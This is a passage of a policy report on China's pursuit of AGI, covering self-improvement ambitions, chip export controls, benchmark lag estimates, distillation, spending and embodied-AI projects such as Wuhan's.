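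MiniMax's experiment probably belongs near the bottom of this scale, since the model chose changes within a loop that people designed. The roadmap gives no timetable for reaching the top. It describes a fairly clear path for software and a harder one for robots and scientific discovery, and it recommends that developers test updates in verified environments before using them. The paper shows that researchers at major Chinese institutions take full self-improvement seriously as a goal, but it doesn't show that anyone has assigned the chips needed to pursue it.

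Zhipu has at least assigned money to a "fully self-training system". It is unclear how much automation this will involve, because training is only one part of developing a model. Tang is interested in more than training. In November 2026, he called recursive self-improvement a critical path to AGI and warned that it would create new risks for human oversight, according to *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026).

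Yao told the AGI-Next panel that self-learning had already begun, but that the change was gradual and so far limited to narrow settings. As an example, he said Anthropic's Claude had written 95% of the code for its own project. He also asked how anyone would recognise success, and whether a profitable trading system would count, or the answer to a scientific question that humans had failed to resolve.

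### Belief or marketing?

Chorzempa calls himself an "outlier" for believing the companies. He points to the stated goals of DeepSeek and Moonshot, and to other companies that talk about self-improvement on earnings calls. Almost all of this is weak evidence, because companies risk little by saying these things. An earnings call may deserve more trust than an interview, since companies can get into trouble for misleading their shareholders, but nobody can easily prove that a company wasn't "trying" to build self-improving AI.

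The companies also have an obvious reason to exaggerate, as Song-Chun Zhu pointed out when he described "AGI" as a fundraising term. Zhipu gives grounds for this suspicion because it has linked AGI to a share listing and self-training to a $5 billion fundraising.

An anonymous engineer at a large Chinese technology company said in *Topology of "China AI"* that most Chinese founders, like most American ones, are businesspeople looking for market opportunities. He also saw a small new group of founders with a technical mission, such as Liang and Wang Xingxing, who founded the robot maker Unitree.

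But if Zhipu raises billions for self-training models and spends the money on them, it is doing frontier research whether or not Tang believes what he says. Motives would matter later, when money became harder to raise. A company that used AGI mainly to attract investors would probably stop talking about it, while one that believed in AGI would look for other ways to fund the work.

People can also believe in AGI without expecting anything like superintelligence. Lin described AGI as an agent that can solve unusual problems that users can't get help with anywhere else. At AGI-Next, Tang used the Chinese term for superintelligence, 超级智能, for something "perhaps exceeding human capabilities in certain areas", a standard that a chess program might meet. People who think of AGI as an excellent product can work hard on it without believing that a few months' lead would be decisive.

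This reading best fits Lin, who also described progress in AI as basically linear and thought people only experience it as a series of sudden leaps. The reading fits Wu badly, and it has fit Tang less well since he began to stress self-improvement. Yao says he had already told audiences in 2022 and 2023 that autonomous learning was the most important part of ASI, though he now works for a company that talks mostly about its users.

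Sheehan's view doesn't necessarily contradict Chorzempa's, because they are mostly talking about different people. Sheehan told Thompson that Americans judge every new result by whether it means AGI is close, and that China's political leadership has not come to believe that it is. That could be true even if several Chinese founders think AGI is close.

Chorzempa is probably right that several companies sincerely want AGI. Tang gave up successful research to work on large models, and people at AGI-Next discussed their weaknesses too frankly for the event to have been purely marketing. The evidence that they are racing is much weaker. None of the four companies represented at AGI-Next claimed that it would be first, and Chorzempa himself calls Chinese labs fast followers.

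### Behaviour that would settle it

The three explanations lead to different choices once AGI conflicts with something else the company wants.

| Choice | AGI as marketing | AGI as a better product | Superintelligence as the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce chips | Customers come first | Research gets what future sales can justify | Research comes first, even if customers leave |
| Investors lose interest | The company stops talking about AGI | Work continues where it pays | Work continues at a loss |
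| An AI researcher that works | The company advertises it | The company sells it | The company uses it to build the next one |
| Unsolved problems such as continual learning | A few papers | Waits for someone else to solve them | Large bets before anyone has a method |

According to Lin, customers were getting most of Alibaba's computing power in January 2026, which is evidence against a push for superintelligence. That may have changed since, because Alibaba has spent heavily on new capacity. The share that goes to Qwen's researchers would be better evidence of Alibaba's priorities than the total. If Alibaba cut research to meet its cash-flow target but kept building data centres for customers, Wu's speech would look more like a vision for selling cloud services.

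Zhipu's aims are easier to test because it has said what the money it raises is for and, as a listed company, has to account for how it uses it. Spending on large training runs and automated research would support Tang's claims, while a shift towards sales staff and custom projects for government clients would support Zhu's suspicion.

The test for MiniMax, as for DeepSeek, is whether it would hold back a model that is good at choosing research questions. Selling the model immediately would bring in revenue but would also give competitors the same help. If MiniMax kept the model to itself, outsiders might notice only that the company's models had started to improve faster than one would expect from the chips it has.

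## Does China have the chips and money to compete at the frontier?

The best Chinese AI models trail the best American ones by roughly four to eight months, depending on who measures and what they test. Chinese companies have kept the gap that small with a small fraction of their American rivals' chips and money. The US government is now making it harder for them to get chips, and American companies are making their models harder to copy.

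### How far behind are Chinese models?

Evaluators measure the lag in months by finding an older American model that performs about as well as the new Chinese one and counting the time between their releases. Epoch AI, a research group, bases its estimates on its Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. Two government bodies run their own tests: the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which reports its results in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. DeepSeek has published an estimate for its own V4 model, quoted by CFR, an American think tank. The newest figure is an Epoch estimate reported in Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026).

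| Source | Comparison | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 on average (from 4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight and closed models since January 2026 | 4 on average |
| DeepSeek, April 2026 | V4 and the frontier | 3 to 6 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | V4 Pro and American models in five fields | 8 |
| AISI, July 2026 | V4 Pro and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 against closed models, on hacking | 4 to 7 |
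| Epoch AI, relayed in November 2026 | GLM-5.3 and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 |

Epoch's averages cover different periods, and the seven-month figure compares countries, while the four-month figure compares open-weight models from anywhere with closed ones. The four-month figure also mostly describes Chinese companies, because the highest-scoring open models in Epoch's 2026 data are Chinese.

The four-month figure may understate how far Chinese models lag. Over the same period, Epoch AI found an average gap of eight points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Scores for single models are also imprecise. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, but its margin of error runs from about 148 to 159, a range that includes the scores of both GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

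CAISI's method comes from school exams, where examiners estimate each student's ability and each question's difficulty together. Each model *i* gets an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. On CAISI's scale, DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 460 points below GPT-5.5, which gives GPT-5.5 about 13 times the odds of solving any given task. If V4 Pro solved a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time.

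How V4 Pro compares with American models depends heavily on the choice of tests. It scored 96% or 97% on all three of CAISI's mathematics benchmarks, close to GPT-5.5. On PortBench, an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another programming language, it scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78%. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 looked about as good as American models released two months earlier. The Decoder suspects CAISI of having a political agenda, but the centre committed to its list of benchmarks beforehand, so it couldn't drop the ones DeepSeek did well on.

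AISI tested only hacking. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short, single-skill tasks and almost seven months behind on a simulated attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI has fewer tests like the simulated attack and treats them as weaker evidence. If the pattern holds outside hacking, though, Chinese models are further behind on long, independent work than on short tasks, and an AGI would have to be good at long, independent work.

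### Is the lag growing?

Several widely reported figures suggest that the AI gap between the US and China has almost disappeared. Caixin Global (2026) reported a gap of 2.7%, citing Stanford University's AI Index. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June, down from 9% a month earlier, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. By October the figure was about 3%, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

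Nobody can convert these percentages into months. On a test that nearly every model passes, such as CAISI's mathematics benchmarks, the best model can't score much higher than the others. An average over many such tests will show a small gap even if the models differ greatly on hard problems.

Estimates disagree on whether the gap is narrowing. AISI found that open models released between January and September 2025 were 6 to 10 months behind on hacking, compared with the 4 to 7 months it found in 2026. Epoch AI had earlier put open models 3 months and about 7 points behind closed ones, a slightly smaller gap than in 2026. CAISI thinks the gap between the countries is widening, but The Decoder cites an independent index on which it has stayed roughly constant.

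These results are easier to reconcile if American progress has sped up, because a six-month lag then means a larger gap in capability. CFR suggests that American companies are pulling ahead by using AI to develop their next models, and notes the large gains of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both announced in April 2026. AISI warned that its figures couldn't be used to predict whether open models would repeat those gains.

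*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, on the same simulated network attack, which has 32 steps. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. In another test, K3 failed to use any of 41 flaws in the Chrome browser to run code of its own choosing, while the best American models succeeded with an average of 20.

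China's lag in months has probably been fairly steady, while the difference in ability it represents has grown. K3's results look bad for China, but they are consistent with a steady lag. The model came out only about three months after Mythos Preview, and a Chinese developer still four to seven months behind would have had similar results. The November estimate of six to seven months is also close to Epoch's long-run average.

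In June, David Sacks, until recently the White House's AI adviser, also put the American lead at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Ahmed warns that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind as new restrictions take effect.

### Where the chips come from

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Chinese developers have responded by combining several sources of computing power, each with limits.

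**Buying from Nvidia.** Nvidia designed weaker chips for China to comply with US export rules, but the US government has repeatedly changed which ones it allows. In December 2025 Donald Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, a powerful chip from its older H-series, to approved Chinese customers if the government received a quarter of the revenue. This didn't lead to dependable sales. In August 2026 Nvidia assumed no data-centre revenue from China in its forecast for the next quarter, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA's AI Empire Crushes Q2 Estimates*.

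**Buying from Huawei.** China's best-known alternative to Nvidia's chips is Huawei's Ascend series. Chinese factories can't buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits, which only the Dutch company ASML makes, so they struggle to mass-produce chips that match the speed of Nvidia's. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep them from sitting idle, and US export controls have covered this memory since December 2024.

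Liang Wenfeng's figures give an idea of the shortage. If the leaked transcript is right, an internet giant was getting about 160,000 of Huawei's newest chips, and training a model as large as the biggest American ones would take 200,000. One of China's richest technology companies could therefore devote its whole allotment to a single model and still not have enough. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, also thinks that China's chip industry struggles to supply enough computing power for training, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). (The "SI" stands for superintelligence, which VOA uses as another word for ordinary AI.)

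Some restricted chips are smuggled into China, apparently including the "noncompliant" ones that Liang mentioned, but neither buyers nor sellers have any reason to publish the quantities. According to the Ukrainian news site Fraza, the latest American rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the US government sees as possible routes around the controls.

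A company can also rent chips in a foreign data centre and use them over the internet. Moonshot rents the computing power it trains on and prefers foreign providers, according to a source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Triolo says Alibaba also relies heavily on foreign data centres.

On 19 November 2026 the US Commerce Department began to close this route. Operators of certain foreign data centres now need a licence to provide large amounts of advanced computing power to companies headquartered in China. Those already doing so have until 17 February 2027 to get one. Officials will decide case by case, so the effect will depend on how many licences they grant.

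If Moonshot loses all its foreign computing power, it expects to wait at least 12 months between major releases instead of the usual six. The Business Times' source didn't think capacity in China could make up the difference, and estimated that Kimi K4 could slip to around the middle of 2027. Moonshot is looking for more computers in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training.

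Longer gaps between releases would add to the lag even if each new model were as good as planned. A company's newest model is three months old on average if it releases one every six months, and six months old if it releases one every 12 months. The national lag would grow by less than three months if another Chinese company released a good model in between. Moonshot's rivals are also exposed, though Zhipu and DeepSeek less than others because they have worked with Huawei on systems built around its chips. Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether such systems can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance.

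### How large is the gap in computing power?

In 2025 Epoch estimated that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's known AI clusters and China had about 15%. The estimate missed most of the world's chips, and undisclosed chips are the hardest to count. Counting the chips in a country also doesn't show how many its companies use, since the Chinese company Moonshot, for example, may use chips in Malaysia or Europe.

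The difference between leading companies may be greater. Epoch's estimates suggest that OpenAI used about 11 times as much computing power to train GPT-5 as Moonshot used to train Kimi K2.5, and that xAI used about 86 times as much to train Grok 4. Both ratios fall within Lin Junyang's guess of 10 to 100 times. But Epoch labels its figures for the two American models "speculative", so the ratios could be far off.

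The same data show how much less computing power a follower can need. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came out about half a year after Grok 4 and scored slightly higher on Epoch's index, 148.2 against 147.4. Even if Epoch's computing estimates are off by a factor of several, Moonshot matched the American model with a small fraction of the computing power.

### How much is each side spending?

After their first-quarter results, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, 77% more than in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. Amazon and Alphabet later raised their plans. The Chinese figures below use a rate of about seven yuan to the dollar.

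| Who | Spending | Approximate rate |
|---|---|---|
| Four American companies | Plans for 2026 | $725 billion a year |
| Alibaba | 50.5 billion yuan in the quarter to September 2026 | $28 billion a year |
| Tencent | $1.8 billion in one quarter of late 2025 | $7 billion a year |
| Bank of China | 1 trillion yuan over five years | $28 billion a year |

ByteDance is privately owned and, unlike the others, doesn't publish accounts. Even if it spent twice as much as Alibaba, the three Chinese companies together would spend about an eighth as much as the four American ones. These totals include data centres that serve customers, and Amazon's also includes warehouses, so they don't measure spending on AGI.

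Chinese state funding is far too small to make up the difference. In May 2024, Reuters reported that China had set up the third phase of its semiconductor fund, known as the "Big Fund", with 344 billion yuan (about $48 billion). The four American companies plan to spend that much in less than a month, while the fund has to last for years.

The state also spends its money differently. Most of its visible spending goes to the supply of computing power and to users. The Big Fund invests in chip factories, equipment and materials. Bank of China's trillion yuan also has to cover robotics and new materials. Cities like Chongqing subsidise companies that rent computing power. The main exception so far is the state money in DeepSeek's second funding round.

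More money might not help much in the short run, since Liang doubted he could find enough chips to spend even the money he had. Chinese companies therefore spend little partly because of the chip controls, so their low spending isn't a separate weakness. Money matters more in the long run because it pays for the factories that could relieve the shortage.

### How to follow cheaply

A developer that starts later already knows that a frontier model can be built. OpenAI had to pay for failed experiments before it found out how to build its models. A later developer can skip most of those experiments and read the research that American and Chinese developers publish.

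Developers can save more through distillation, which involves sending large numbers of questions to a stronger model and training their own model to produce similar answers. The answers are most useful if they include the stronger model's reasoning, because the developer's model then learns the steps as well as the result. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude linked to suspected distillation, and attributed them to developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu. OpenAI has made similar accusations against people associated with Moonshot.

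These companies have a commercial interest in making the accusation, and Moonshot says K3's gains came from changes to its architecture. The evidence about Zhipu is harder to dismiss. Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, but an anonymous source told The Business Times that the release was delayed partly by safeguards against distillation. If so, Zhipu was presumably getting something valuable from distillation.

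Chinese developers have also learned to get more out of each chip. Zhipu says that its GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, performs as well as models three or four times that size. Outside evaluators have found low running costs in other Chinese models. AISI spent about $85 running a long hacking test with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with V4 Pro, although V4 Pro did not get as far. CAISI found V4 Pro cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks.

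Some of the catching up may be narrower than the scores suggest. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, a newsletter article from August 2026, says that many laboratories buy training data for the benchmarks where they lag. It treats Zhipu's published scores as real and doesn't accuse the company of cheating, but it judges that GLM-5.3 is probably narrower than its best American rivals. Similar narrowness in V4 Pro would also help explain why it did worse on CAISI's unpublished tests than on the ones DeepSeek reported.

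Distillation can't fully replace chips. Developers first pretrain a model on an enormous amount of text to give it basic abilities, then post-train it to use those abilities for particular tasks. Kyle Chan told VOA that distillation mostly helps with post-training, so blocking it will first slow the updates that companies make between flagship models. He expects limits on rented computing power to have a major impact on the large pretraining runs that flagship models need.

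When an American company keeps its strongest model for its own researchers or a few trusted customers, Chinese developers can learn that it exists but can't distil it, because they can't collect its answers. They also get no help with problems that American companies haven't solved, such as continual learning. A steady six-month lag is therefore poor evidence of how fast Chinese companies would progress with nobody ahead of them.

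### Would electricity, talent or data make up for the chips?

People who expect China to catch up often point to resources it has in abundance, but Qian argues that none of these will let it overtake America while a slowdown lasts, because China is limited by its supply of chips and memory.

China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and power is useful for AI only to those who have chips. Qian accepts that cheap electricity helps Chinese companies run less efficient chips.

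**Talent.** Some famous researchers have returned to China, including Moonshot's Yang Zhilin and Tencent's Yao Shunyu, but Qian thinks they are exceptions. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Chinese labs pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones, and their researchers have fewer chips to test ideas.

**Data.** The Chinese state can collect a lot of data on its citizens, but Qian doubts that this helps much in training a frontier model. Only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese, and platforms such as WeChat keep their content from outsiders, so Chinese and American developers pretrain mostly on the same Western text. She cites an estimate that post-training will take 55% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined computing power by late 2026, up from about 5% in early 2024. Post-training requires specialised data that a surveillance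 system doesn't produce, and China's industry for producing such data is at a much earlier stage than America's.

The best objection is that Qian counts researchers, when a small number of excellent ones may be enough. By the end of 2025 DeepSeek had only a twentieth as many staff as Anthropic, but it still built a model that CAISI placed eight months behind the frontier. The figure of 87 in 100 also leaves out people who never left China, and Qian herself notes that DeepSeek's success shows China can train good researchers at home. If the next large advance comes from an idea, as Liang expects with continual learning, a small Chinese team could find it first.

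Still, someone has to test a new idea at scale and then train a large model with it. If a Chinese team published its idea, as DeepSeek usually does, American companies could do both with many more chips. The team would probably have to keep the idea secret to gain a lasting lead.

Qian's argument about electricity is also stronger for the next year or two than for the next decade. If Huawei becomes able to make enough chips, even inefficient ones, China's power stations will become much more valuable.

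### Is the focus on applications a choice?

A country without enough chips would probably talk about efficiency and applications whatever its goals, because it couldn't win a contest over the size of training runs and would have good reason to compete on price and usefulness instead. The behaviour that makes China look uninterested in AGI might therefore only show that it lacks the chips to race.

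Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes China's other races to both the constraints on its industry and Beijing's policy focus. The balance between the two seems to differ for companies and the state.

Chinese AI companies probably focus on small, cheap models more because computing power is scarce than because they prefer them. They pursue large-scale computing whenever they can get it. Moonshot rents chips on other continents, and Zhipu designed GLM-5.5 with about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as GLM-5.4.

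Beijing's interest in applications looks more like a choice because it predates the chip shortage. The Internet Plus policy dates from 2015, and the 2017 AI plan, issued five years before the main chip controls, had mostly industrial targets. The state also seems to care more about making its own chips than about getting its developers the best available ones. In August 2025, Bloomberg reported that Chinese authorities had urged companies to avoid Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed for China, after Washington had allowed its sale again. A government racing toward AGI would more likely have told companies to buy as many as they could.

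There are other explanations for that episode. The authorities raised security concerns about the chip, and they may have thought that relying on Nvidia would leave China worse off if Washington changed its policy again. A government that expected the race to last ten years could also sacrifice a year of progress to build up Huawei, so the episode is good evidence that China isn't in a hurry but weaker evidence that it lacks ambition.

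Easing the controls would help show whether Chinese companies focus on applications by choice or because they lack chips. Suppose Washington let them buy as many of Nvidia's best chips as they wanted. If Beijing let them and they trained much larger models, a shortage of chips had been holding them back. If most of the new chips went to serving customers, the focus on applications was a real preference. If Beijing blocked the imports, it would be putting self-sufficiency ahead of both larger models and applications. The test would be risky for Washington, because much larger Chinese models would also mean that Chinese developers had started to catch up.

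The November 2026 rule may provide some of the same information at less risk. If Moonshot loses its rented chips, Chinese officials will have to decide whether to give it scarce Huawei chips that would otherwise go to companies with hundreds of millions of customers.

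## Can wide deployment be a route to AGI?

Deployment and frontier research compete for chips, but several prominent Chinese scientists expect AI to become generally intelligent partly by working in factories, cities and robots, where it can learn things it couldn't learn from text. If they are right, a country could move toward AGI through a policy like AI Plus without appearing to race.

The proposed mechanism is a loop. Zhang Peng, Zhipu's chief executive, outlined it in an interview that Qian quotes in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*:

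1. Developers build a "brain" that can handle language and images and judge what is going on around it.
2. They give it a world model, which predicts how its surroundings will change if it does something.
3. They connect it to a body, such as a robot, so that it can act.
4. The result of each action goes back into training. The model improves, acts again and learns from that too.

A car factory illustrates the appeal of wide deployment as a route to AGI. *China's Embodied AI*, a CSET study (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025), describes robots that move around an assembly line and switch from building a sports car to a light truck. Each robot records what happens when it handles a part and shares the record with the others, so they all learn from one robot's mistake.

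For wide deployment to produce AGI and not just better robots, the robots' records have to reach whoever trains the general model, and what the model learns from them has to carry over to unrelated work. A robot that gets better at fitting car doors is a commercial success, but it is a step toward AGI only if learning to fit doors also makes the model better at, say, planning an experiment.

### What has Wuhan built?

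*Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) describes an attempt to run the loop across a whole city. Hannas is CSET's lead analyst and used to be the CIA's senior expert on Chinese open sources.

Two groups run the work from the same development zone in Wuhan, an industrial city in central China. In May 2021 the zone, Huawei and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation (CASIA) announced a 通用人工智能 ("general artificial intelligence") platform to serve the city's industry, commerce and science. Wang Jinqiao, CASIA's deputy chief engineer, directs CASIA's local institute, Wuhan AI Research.

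Peking University leads the other group, which dates from November 2022. The group is building a "large-scale social simulator", a virtual society for testing policies. Its executive director is Wu Zhiqiang, a former engineering professor in Ohio, and its chief scientist is Song-Chun Zhu, the dean of BIGAI.

The two CSET studies from 2025 let readers separate what the groups had built from what they hoped for. A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second, and an exaflop is a thousand petaflops.

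| Part of the project | In place by early 2025 | Planned or hoped for |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | An AI centre with 400 petaflops, beside a supercomputing centre | 30 exaflops across the city in 2025 |
| General model | Zidong Taichu 3.0, a multimodal model with a claimed 100 billion parameters | AGI |
| Use by firms | About 300 companies using the AI centre, and more than 200 joint applications | A model that learns from all this use |
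| Social simulator | Version 1.0 | A tool for governing large cities |
| Robots | An agreement to create a centre for collecting robot data | The largest such centre in China |
| Rest of the country | A slogan about "serving the whole country" | National rollout if Wuhan succeeds |

The AI centre is small by frontier standards. One Nvidia H100 chip delivers roughly a petaflop at a precision developers often use for training. If the centre's 400 petaflops are measured at the same precision, it has the equivalent of about 400 such chips, compared with the 20,000 or so that Liang Wenfeng says DeepSeek has. The 30-exaflop total would equal far more chips, but it covers many centres, including ones that belong to a university and to telecoms companies.

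The companies' use of the centre doesn't show that the loop is running. One user, a gene-sequencing institute, could rent computing power for years without producing anything that helps a general model. Hannas and colleagues call such users "grist for the evolving AGI platform", but don't show that any user's data went back into Zidong Taichu or improved it.

The simulator is also somewhat removed from the physical world. It draws on data about real people and public services, but an AI that practised on simulated citizens would partly learn its designers' assumptions about how people behave. Its developers want it to give early warnings, track population flows and show how a policy might play out. These uses would interest planners and police whether or not AGI ever arrived. Hannas and colleagues say a guide from China's main science-funding agency confirms state backing for the simulator,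 but the passage they quote calls for simulations "driven by physical processes" and mentions neither Wuhan nor society.

Part of the case depends on translation. Hannas and colleagues translate the 2021 platform's aim, 自主可控通用人工智能, as "autonomously controllable AGI". Chinese officials commonly use 自主可控 for technology that China can make and run without foreign suppliers, so the partners may have been promising general-purpose AI under Chinese control. That would suit a joint project with Huawei to help local industry. In January 2025, CSET's own translators used "general purpose AI" for 通用人工智能 in their English version of Yuan's interview article *Song-Chun Zhu* (2025). They explained that Chinese writers usually use the term to mean broadly capable AI rather than AI that resembles human thought.

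Zhu wants more than a general-purpose tool. He told Yuan that general AI must be able to complete unlimited tasks, notice for itself what needs doing, and make decisions based on its own values. So at least one of the scientists in charge is aiming at something like AGI. But the city's industrial programme would make sense without him, and nobody has yet shown that it is bringing his goal closer.

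### China's other paths

CSET has argued for years that outsiders pay too much attention to China's large language models. Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *China’s Advanced AI Research*, surveyed about 30 organisations and sorted them by approach:

- **Mainstream machine learning.** The survey lists Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and Pengcheng Lab, among others. Huawei's investment plan assumed general AI by 2030, followed by a superintelligence that would improve itself.
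- **Brain-inspired AI.** These researchers study biological brains for ideas or try to copy them in detail. Huang Tiejun founded the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) partly for this purpose. Pu Muming runs a Chinese Academy of Sciences centre that maps the wiring of whole brains, and Feng Jianfeng heads an institute at Fudan University with a very large collection of brain data. CASIA, where Xu Bo and Zeng Yi work, combines this approach with mainstream methods.
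- **Brain-computer interfaces.** These connect people to machines, in the hope that the two together can do more than either alone. Gao Xiaorong and Gao Shangkai lead this work in a laboratory at Tsinghua University.

Embodied AI has since become the most fashionable alternative. Premier Li Qiang first included it in the government's annual work report in March 2025. A few months earlier, China's National Library of Standards had published a guide to grading embodied systems, with AGI as the highest grade. Hannas and colleagues conclude that influential scientists and policymakers see "no contradiction" between practical applications and AGI. Tan Tieniu, a leading computer-vision researcher, goes further and calls embodied intelligence "the only way" for AI to keep developing.

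The CSET studies establish that China is funding many kinds of research, but it is much less clear that the alternatives to large language models work. The Chinese models that evaluators place within months of the frontier are all large language models. Two of the companies behind them, DeepSeek and Moonshot, were founded after CSET's 2022 survey. Scientists who run robotics or brain institutes also have as much reason to call their fields essential to AGI as founders have to promise AGI to investors.

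Hannas and colleagues admit that embodiment "will not lead automatically to AGI". They also say outsiders struggle to tell whether skills that robots learn in simulation transfer to the real world. Other analysts are more cautious about the link between embodied AI and AGI. In *Embodied AI*, a report for the German research institute MERICS, Chang, Arcesati and Junusova (2026) list economic growth and military power among the benefits that China's policymakers expect, and add AGI with "possibly" in brackets. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) says that leadership in embodied AI could "in theory" put China ahead in a race to AGI.

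### Self-improvement with a body

Qian offers an explanation for why so many Chinese researchers hold this view. Qian finds that Chinese scientists, like American ones, expect AI to improve itself, but more often by acting in the physical world than by writing code.

She traces the idea through some of the country's best-known researchers. Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, says AI needs embodiment to understand the physical world. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua, who pioneered the field in China in the 1980s, expects AI to interact first with people through language, then with virtual worlds, and finally with the physical one. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, also puts embodied interaction last. Companies are building parts of the loop. Ant Group, for example, has released a "universal brain" for robots and describes it as a step toward AGI. Local governments have paid for "boot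 camps" where hundreds of robots, some remotely controlled by people, practise everyday tasks.

Qian thinks the idea is spreading upward from scientists to the leadership. Zheng Nanning, the professor who briefed Xi's Politburo in April 2025, sees AGI as machines that can perceive, act and adapt in the physical and social world. State-backed laboratories justify AGI research as a contribution to AI Plus, so money meant for diffusion may be funding AGI research that ministers did not request. This partly supports the Jamestown Foundation's view that Beijing is pursuing AGI and diffusion at once, though Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled". She thinks officials probably support robots because the workforce is shrinking.

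The theory also suits China, which has too few chips but many factories, and so has good reason to hope that deploying AI in factories can lead to AGI. Zhu came close to making this argument when he complained to Yuan that an American "narrative" presents data, computing power and chips as barriers that other countries can't overcome, and counted China's large population and varied industries as advantages. But he also promotes an approach called "small data, big tasks", which fits poorly with the argument, because an AI that can learn from a little data gains less from a country that produces a lot of it.

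Qian has the same suspicion about the United States, which has plenty of chips but less manufacturing, and whose companies expect AGI to come from software. She warns that if each country's idea of AGI reflects what it already controls, neither will easily recognise what the other is building.

This belief may be true even though it is convenient, and a shortage of chips can't be the only reason people find it attractive. Fortune's *‘Godmother of AI’ and tech entrepreneurs draw investors by pivoting from chatbots* (2026) describes American researchers, including Fei-Fei Li, who are raising money for world models. Conversely, DeepSeek is so short of chips that Qian's explanation would lead us to expect it to be interested in robots, but Liang wants to leave them until last.

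### Does industrial data make a general model smarter?

A direct test would be fairly simple to design. A developer would train two copies of a model with the same computing power, give only one of them data from factories or robots, and compare the two on tasks that involve no machinery. Neither the CSET studies nor Qian's article describes such an experiment, and the "self-evolving embodied AI" that she attributes to Tsinghua researchers is only a proposal. The evidence is indirect, and most of it counts against the idea for now.

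Recent progress at the frontier has come more from computing power and post-training than from wide deployment. Liang blamed DeepSeek's lag on chips and data labelling, not on a lack of experience in the physical world. He also told investors that he saw no ceiling to scaling language models at either China's or America's present level, according to the unconfirmed transcript in The Low Down. If he is right, developers don't yet need another source of intelligence.

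Liang rejects the theory more directly. He considers world models "irrelevant" to reaching higher levels of intelligence, according to ChinaTalk. One investor asked him whether AI would eventually have to learn from something like a physical model of the world, since humans evolved for so long before they had language. In The Low Down's translation, Liang agreed that DeepSeek would end up working on embodied AI, but said this was because people need help with food, clothing, housing and travel. Unlike Zhang Bo, he sees robots as a use for advanced AI rather than a way to achieve it.

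Learning through physical trial and error is also slow. A coding agent can test a solution and try again within minutes, and a developer can run thousands of copies at once. A robot has to physically carry out each attempt, and somebody may have to reset the parts before the next one. According to the consultancy APCO, China shipped about 90% of the world's humanoid robots in 2025 and aims to have 10,000 in commercial use by the end of 2026. Working eight hours a day, those 10,000 robots would record 80,000 hours of experience daily, but much of it would consist of the same few movements. Cars and ordinary factory machines could add much more. Simulation could speed up learning if the skills transferred to real machines.

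Another problem is getting the data back. Many Chinese firms run DeepSeek's open model on their own closed systems, so DeepSeek learns nothing from their use of it. The free models that help AI spread cheaply across China therefore tend to cut off the feedback that is supposed to make deployment a route to AGI.

The best evidence that AI can learn from use comes from software. The Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, said in September 2025 that it had built a "self-evolving closed loop", which records how AI agents use tools in real tasks and trains the model on those records. It also claimed its system had found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. Qian thinks this is, by most technical readings, an attempt at recursive self-improvement. If the institute's claims hold up, AI can learn from use, but the tasks were done on computers and needed no robots.

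Some of the disagreement is about what counts as AGI. Hannas and colleagues quote a paper by Wang Yequan of BAAI and a colleague in Singapore that suggests embodied AI might belong in the definition. If AGI must be able to repair a pipe, it will need experience with pipes or a very good simulation of them. If it only has to match skilled people at most cognitive tasks, it may never need a body. Such a system would be enough to automate AI research, so it matters more to anyone worried about superintelligence.

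Wide deployment could therefore lead to AGI, but this is unproven, and language models currently look like the faster route. The deployment route would become more plausible if language models stopped improving, or if an experiment showed that robot data helps with unrelated tasks.

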